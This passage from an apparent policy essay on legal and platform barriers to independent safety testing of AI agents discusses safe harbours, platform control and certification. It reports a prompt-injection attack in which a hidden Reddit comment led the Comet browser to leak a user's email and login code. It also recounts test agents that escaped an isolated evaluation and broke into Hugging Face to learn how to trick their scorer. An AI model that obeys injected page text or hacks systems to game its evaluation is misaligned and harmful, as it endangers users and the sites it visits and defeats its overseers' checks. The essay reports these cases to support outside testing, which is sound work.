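Platform owners make similar promises about flaws in their own systems. GitHub, a code-hosting service, treats research that follows its policy as authorized under the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. IBM's (2025) policy covers good-faith searches for security flaws. No major platform owner appears to have extended such a promise to people who test another company's agent on the owner's service.

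### Why one company's promise is not enough

If an agent's developer adopts HackerOne's AI terms, a researcher testing the agent on Amazon has the developer's permission but still needs Amazon's. The terms cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and a developer can't waive Amazon's rights. The developer also promises support, which might include a letter confirming that her research was authorized. The letter could help her show good faith, but it wouldn't reopen a closed Amazon account. HackerOne's announcement left unclear whether the support includes paying her lawyers.

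A company that owns both the agent and the platform can authorize the whole test. Google, for example, could do this for Gemini in its own Android apps. If owners authorized tests only of their own agents, those agents would be easier to test than rival agents.

### Would a shared safe harbour close the gap?

Platform owners and agent developers could adopt common terms for testing. For example, a researcher might have to:

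- use her own accounts, or test accounts that the owner supplies;
- change pages only in her own browser;
- stop before placing an order, unless the shop has agreed to receive it;
- keep her traffic below a fixed limit;
- report serious flaws to both companies, and wait a set time before publishing.

In return, both companies would waive their terms for the test, leave her accounts open and not block the agent. If the model supplier also agreed, that would be enough for the read-only marketplace test. It would also allow most prompt-injection tests, because no other customer would see the hostile text.

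Common terms would still bind only the companies that adopted them. HackerOne's standard wording could spare a researcher from negotiating 100 separate agreements to test an agent on 100 websites, but she would need all 100 owners to adopt it.

A statute could bind every owner. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) proposed using the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill on researchers' access to social-media platforms' data. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

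Copying an existing protection into a new statute wouldn't be enough, because the Justice Department's definition could exclude tests for bias and the DSA's rule covers only public data. A useful law would need to cover tests for flaws in both the agent and the website it visits, bar civil claims under the CFAA and section 1201, and override contract terms that forbid such tests.

Even then, the owner could block the agent. A law that required owners to admit test agents would have to specify how many tests a small shop must accept and who pays if one goes wrong. The DSA avoids the worst of this problem by applying only to very large platforms. A similar threshold would be sensible for agent testing, though it would exclude small shops, where an agent might behave differently.

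### What owners have to fear

Owners' most serious objection is that attackers will pose as researchers. X told the Commission that people claiming to study systemic risks might be collecting information for businesses or hostile governments. The British government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover.

The Commission answered that X could limit the exemption to researchers who meet the legal conditions and still use technical checks to catch everyone else. Bekavac and Palmieri are more critical of X's related argument about confidentiality, because X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. On the British objection, The Record reports that countries with less restrictive laws, including Belgium and the Netherlands, have not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. That is reassuring about security research in general, but those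 countries have little experience with people testing AI agents.

Rival companies could also pose as researchers, for instance to collect a shop's prices or train a competing agent. The DSA helps to keep them out by requiring researchers to be independent of commercial interests. If a safe harbour for agents included the same requirement, it might also exclude commercial auditors, who could be better equipped than a university to run large tests.

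Harm to customers is a good reason to restrict some tests. The conditions above would rule out planted listings, which strangers' agents might read. They would do less to prevent accidents, such as an agent ignoring its instructions and ordering something, so a shop could reasonably ask testers to use accounts that can't pay.

Good faith is also easier to judge afterwards than at the moment of access. A court can read a researcher's plan and examine her records, whereas a bot-blocker must allow or refuse a request within a fraction of a second. An independent body could vet testers and register the keys they use to sign their agents' requests, so that owners wouldn't have to judge each tester's motives. But owners could then use the signatures to identify test visits and serve them cleaner pages than their customers' agents see.

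## Does owners' control help or hinder safety evaluation?

Owners' control is more useful for stopping a dangerous agent than for finding out which agents are dangerous. A platform owner can see what every agent does on its servers and can shut one out within minutes, which no outside researcher can do. But the owner may sell a competing agent, and can use the same power to prevent tests it doesn't like. The main proposals for reform would let more people use agents but would do little for people who want to test agents by attacking them.

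### The owners' best case

Platform owners pay for many of an agent's mistakes. If the grocery customer's agent orders 40 cartons of oat milk instead of four, the grocer may have to collect the extra cartons, refund her and throw some away. If an attacker hijacks several hundred customers' agents, the grocer has to handle the disputed payments, and the agent's developer may not hear about the attack for days. The grocer has to handle returns even if customers blame the agent, as the Ninth Circuit thought Comet's users would if Comet made a bad choice.

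Owners also have a good reason to want agents to identify themselves. A customer whose agent sends her order to a strange address sees only that one order. A shop that can recognise the agent may notice that 200 customers' orders have gone to the same address, all through the same developer's product. It can then block that product without blocking other agents. If the agents pose as ordinary Chrome users, the shop has to investigate each account separately or block far more people than necessary.

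An owner's records may also show what attackers actually do to agents and how often they succeed. Researchers rarely get this evidence, and a red-team test shows only what an attacker could make an agent do. Publishing the records would help everyone who builds or tests agents, but owners have little reason to disclose their own security problems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents had escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated, where OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI says the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation.

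Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its own AI-assisted monitoring detected, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The intruders had reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models on its site. It published this account on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

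OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents were behind the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. According to KQED, Hugging Face had by then shut down the intrusion by itself.

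OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, which is strong evidence that owners need to be able to cut off a dangerous agent without waiting for its developer. The incident is much weaker evidence on whether owners should be able to ban customers' agents, because a shopping agent uses an account that its user is entitled to use. Terms of service would not have stopped the break-in, and a law requiring websites to admit customers' agents would not have required Hugging Face to tolerate it.

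Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but it could not determine from them which model was behind the attack or why. The explanation came from OpenAI's records. At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that most of the agents had attacked Hugging Face to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting their answers.

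OpenAI chose who conducted that investigation and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and that OpenAI made redactions. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also praised OpenAI's openness, but readers have to trust that nothing important happened outside the agreed week. Forlini points out that OpenAI's own 37-page report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents.

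When Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked its requests. It instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. Even a large, well-known company can therefore struggle to prove its good faith to an automated filter, and a university team would probably do no better. Hugging Face says the incident isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

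### California sues the developer

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the public. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

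California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court had apparently not ruled on the claims by early December.

The California Attorney General's suit could weaken one of the owners' arguments for controlling agents, which is that owners pay when agents go wrong. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, Attorney General Bonta's office objected to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". If courts made developers pay for the damage their agents caused, owners would have less need to exclude agents in advance, though they would still need to stop an attack in progress.

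The lawsuit could also affect outside testers, although it concerns a developer's own evaluation, run with powerful models and reduced safeguards. A university team that runs an agent on a live website creates a much smaller version of the same risk, and would be wise to decide beforehand how to stop the agent.

### Why owners are poor judges of rival agents

An owner that sells its own agent gains when a rival's agent looks unsafe. Scott Morton compares Google's decision to reserve Android features for Gemini with its earlier search deals. Google paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which deprived rivals of the searches they needed to improve. Keeping rival assistants away from Android's best features could have the same effect, and citing safety makes the restriction easier to defend.

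An owner with commercial motives can still be right about safety. Amazon had commercial reasons to exclude Comet, but it was also right that attackers could hijack the browser. Outsiders need independent tests because they can't tell from an owner's motives whether its safety claim is true.

Owners can also interfere with agents in secret. Pattison and colleagues complain that a platform can slow an agent down or quietly block it, leaving the user to assume that the agent works badly. This is a serious problem for testers too, because with an open block they at least know that a result is missing. Suppose a researcher runs 100 attack tests, each starting when the agent reaches a shop's checkout. In 20 of them, the shop secretly keeps redirecting the agent to earlier pages, so it never reaches the checkout. The agent falls for eight of the other 80 attacks, a failure rate of 10%. If the researcher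 counts the 20 stalled runs as resisted attacks, she will report 8%.

An owner could also make its own agent look safer without cheating. It might invite friendly testers, let them test only its latest version, or delay a bad report until it had fixed the problem. Some of these choices are reasonable. But if every published test were run on those terms, outsiders couldn't tell whether the owner's agent was safer than the agents the owner blocked.

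### What an outsider found in Comet

In August 2025, the browser company Brave published one of the best-known outside findings about an agent. Its researchers found that Comet didn't properly separate the user's request from the contents of the page it was reading. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained a hidden malicious comment. Comet then obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted them where the attacker could read them.

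Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, but after a second one Brave believed the problem was solved. Brave published its findings on 20 August, then added that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. In October, Brave described a related weakness in which Comet followed text in images that was barely visible to people.

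Brave makes a rival browser with its own AI assistant, so it had a commercial reason to look for flaws in Comet and publicise them. But Perplexity took the report seriously enough to change its product, and other researchers could repeat the demonstration. Brave's motive is more relevant to which products it chose to test than to whether the flaws were real. Its reports don't show that Comet was worse than other agents, including Brave's own.

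A rule that protected only researchers without commercial interests, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, would have excluded Brave. That seems a mistake for this kind of research, because competitors know the technology and have a strong incentive to find each other's flaws. A more sensible rule would require them to disclose their interest and publish enough detail for others to check the result.

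Perplexity's users could have learned about the flaw from Perplexity, but developers generally publish little about the safety of their agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents had a system card (a document describing a product's capabilities and risks) for the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

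Developers can publish safety tests they have already run even if a shop bans their agents, so platform owners aren't to blame for most of the missing results. But a ban does make it harder for outsiders to supply those results, because they can't easily repeat the tests where customers would use the agent.

### Four conditions for an independent test

A test gives the public a reliable independent check if it meets four conditions:

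- The testers choose the target, meaning both the agent and the websites on which they test it. Otherwise companies can offer only the products and settings they expect to do well.
- The testers can get access without the target's approval. A company that can refuse a test can also make its consent depend on how the testers behave.
- The conditions are realistic. The agent should be the version customers use, on websites like the ones they visit.
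- The testers are free to publish, even if the results are bad. A short delay while the company fixes a dangerous flaw is compatible with this, but an indefinite one isn't.

Brave's work on Comet did well on all four criteria. Brave chose which product to test, didn't need Perplexity's approval, tested a browser that people were using, and published after giving Perplexity time to respond.

METR's investigation was less independent, because OpenAI proposed it, chose the period and let the researchers in. But the researchers could read the agents' private reasoning, which Brave could not do with Comet, so they could explain why the agents had behaved as they did. Outsiders who don't need a company's consent usually see only what customers see, so the public needs both invited and uninvited investigations. The danger is that companies will offer invited investigations as a substitute for uninvited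 ones.

### Should users have a right to send an agent?

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles to limit owners' control. The first is delegation, a presumption that a customer may send an authenticated agent. They compare the agent to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, since in their view blocking that person also blocks the patient.

The second is transparency. Platforms would have to disclose which agents they admit or block and why, and agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for. If a person could have used the website anonymously, her agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it, without naming her.

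Under the third, proportional restriction, an owner may still restrict agents if doing so helps prevent a concrete harm, no milder measure would prevent it, and the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. Preventing fraud, limiting server load or protecting other people's privacy could justify a restriction, but protecting the owner's competitive position could not. A grocer with overloaded servers could limit how many requests each agent made, but would have trouble justifying a complete ban.

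Pattison and colleagues' principles also allow for places meant for people, such as support groups. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent admitted that it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues think the ban is compatible with their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check each edit.

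The third principle depends heavily on safety evaluation. An owner can justify a restriction by pointing to actual incidents or to red-team results that show how a harm could happen. If owners can exclude outside testers, most of the evidence about whether a restriction is justified will come from owners who want the restriction and developers who oppose it.

### The main objections

Owners say that agents threaten the advertising that pays for many websites. Pattison and colleagues reply that the law already lets people use ad blockers. But the law also generally lets websites turn away visitors who use ad blockers, and many websites do. The comparison supports a user's freedom to try an agent more than a website's duty to accept it.

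Companies collecting training data might also disguise their scrapers as customers' agents. The paper cites Cloudflare data from 2025 in which scrapers for AI training produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users. It proposes letting owners block any scraper that fails to identify itself and its user. That would deal with honest and careless scrapers, but not with agents that really work for customers and also collect data.

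The most difficult objection concerns hijacked agents. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to carry verified credentials and stay within the authority their users give them. But a prompt injection makes a properly authorised agent do the wrong thing while its credentials remain valid. The grocer would receive a fraudulent order from a real customer's verified agent. Transparency is still useful because credentials help the grocer trace the problem afterwards and block the product involved, but they don't show that an agent is safe to admit.

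Owners can also cite *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which the US Supreme Court took a narrow view of when competition law makes a company help its rivals. Pattison and colleagues accept that this decision is a serious obstacle to winning a right of access in court, and they want legislators to create that right.

### An economic case for certification

Zhang and Xu reach a more cautious conclusion with a mathematical model of three parties: a user, an agent's developer and a platform. Each has to invest before it knows how the gains will be divided. For example, the developer adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds defences against fraud. Zhang and Xu assume that the parties can't settle everything by contract in advance. The parties therefore bargain later, and whoever can block the agent has more bargaining power.

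They divide the gains using the Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. In an invented example, an agent that works well in one shop would create $90 million of value if the customers (treated as one party), the developer and the shop all cooperated.

1. The shop has a veto. Nothing works unless all three agree, so each gets $30 million. If adapting the agent costs the developer $31 million, it won't bother, and nobody gains anything.
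2. Customers have a right to use the agent. Suppose they and the developer could create $60 million without the shop's help. The shop now adds $30 million if it joins last and nothing if it joins earlier, so its average is $10 million. The customers and the developer get $40 million each, and the developer makes a profit of $9 million.
3. Customers have that right only if the agent is certified. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and prevents $12 million of harm, of which only $4 million would fall on the developer. With an unconditional right, the developer would save money by leaving the safeguard out. If certification requires it, the developer pays for it and still makes $4 million.

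Economists call the problem in the first case hold-up. The second case avoids hold-up but leaves the developer with too little reason to protect other people, so Zhang and Xu favour the third.

Zhang and Xu don't claim that one arrangement is best everywhere. A shopping agent mostly saves its user time, which strengthens the case for letting the user choose. An agent in a messaging app also reads messages from the user's friends, who never agreed to that. Zhang and Xu use the dispute between WeChat and Doubao to illustrate why the platform may deserve more control in messaging.

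The argument for certification depends on a certifier that can measure risk accurately and at a reasonable cost. In the example, if certification cost $10 million instead of $5 million, the developer would lose money and give up. A platform that controlled the standard could therefore restore the veto by making the standard expensive to meet. This is the main worry about Google's eligibility check for Android assistants. The model shows why conditional access could work, but its simulations are illustrative and don't estimate the outcome of any real dispute.

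It also includes no independent tester. The certifier has to find out whether an agent resists attacks, and for prompt injection that means attacking the agent repeatedly, including in ways its developer hadn't thought of.

### What American regulators and Congress could do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, could act against secret blocking under its existing powers. Pattison and colleagues suggest that a company may be deceiving its customers if it sells them a subscription that appears to include full access, then quietly blocks their agents. The company could defend itself by disclosing the block, which would at least help testers. Pattison and colleagues don't think the FTC could create a general right to use agents, since appeals courts struck down two of its major rules in 2025.

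Competition law might apply to a company that redesigned its product purely to keep rivals out. In a 1998 case, an appeals court upheld a finding against C.R. Bard, which had changed its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer fitted. A shop that changed its checkout only to break rival agents could face a similar claim. But the shop could usually cite some security benefit, and a court would then have to decide whether the benefit was real.

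Congress has only started to consider the subject. On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act). Pattison and colleagues describe it as very close to their own work. Warner's ACCESS Act of 2025 would make it easier for people to move their data between platforms and require more interoperability. An earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but Congress never passed it.

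These bills are mainly about competition and consumer choice. A researcher might benefit from them as a customer, but she would still need separate protection for most attack tests.

### A right to use an agent is not a right to attack it

A legal right to use agents would help people study how agents fail in ordinary use. Suppose the grocery customer had a right to send her agent to any shop where she has an account. She could keep a record of its mistakes, and if 1,000 customers each shared records of ten orders, researchers would have 10,000 orders to study. An agent that bought the wrong thing once in every 500 orders would make about 20 mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of its error rate.

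The right would help researchers much less with studying attacks. They can't wait for criminals to target their volunteers, so they have to create the attacks themselves. But the right would cover only what the customer could already do in her account, which doesn't include planting hostile text on the grocer's product pages. Zhang and Xu also expressly exclude automation that bypasses security systems, defeats CAPTCHAs or ignores limits on traffic. If a researcher were testing whether an agent would do those things, the right would stop covering the test as soon as the agent did one of them.

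Changing a page only in the researcher's own browser is a closer case, since she could do it by hand. But the grocer could argue that she was running an experiment rather than shopping. The agent's developer could also close her account with the developer, because a right to delegate would bind only the platform.

The table compares four arrangements by the four conditions.

| Arrangement | Can testers choose the target? | Can they get access without its approval? | Are the conditions realistic? | Can they publish freely? |
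|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's ban on agents | Not on that platform | No | Only as far as a replica matches the real site | Usually, but the results may reveal a breach |
| Owner's certification | Only among agents that pass | No, because the owner influences who passes | Yes for certified agents, but weakened versions can't take part | Depends on the owner's terms |
| Legal right to delegate | Any platform where they have an account | Yes for ordinary use, no for most attacks | Yes for ordinary tasks | Not settled by the right itself |
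| Statutory safe harbour | Any agent or platform the law covers | Protected from claims, but the owner may still block them | Yes, within limits that protect other customers | Yes if the law says so, perhaps after a delay |

The right to delegate and the safe harbour, in the last two rows, would work better together. The right to delegate could give a researcher's agent access to the owner's software, and the safe harbour could protect her when she tried to mislead the agent there. Neither would work well alone for attack tests, because an owner could sue a tester who had only the right to delegate and block one who had only the safe harbour.
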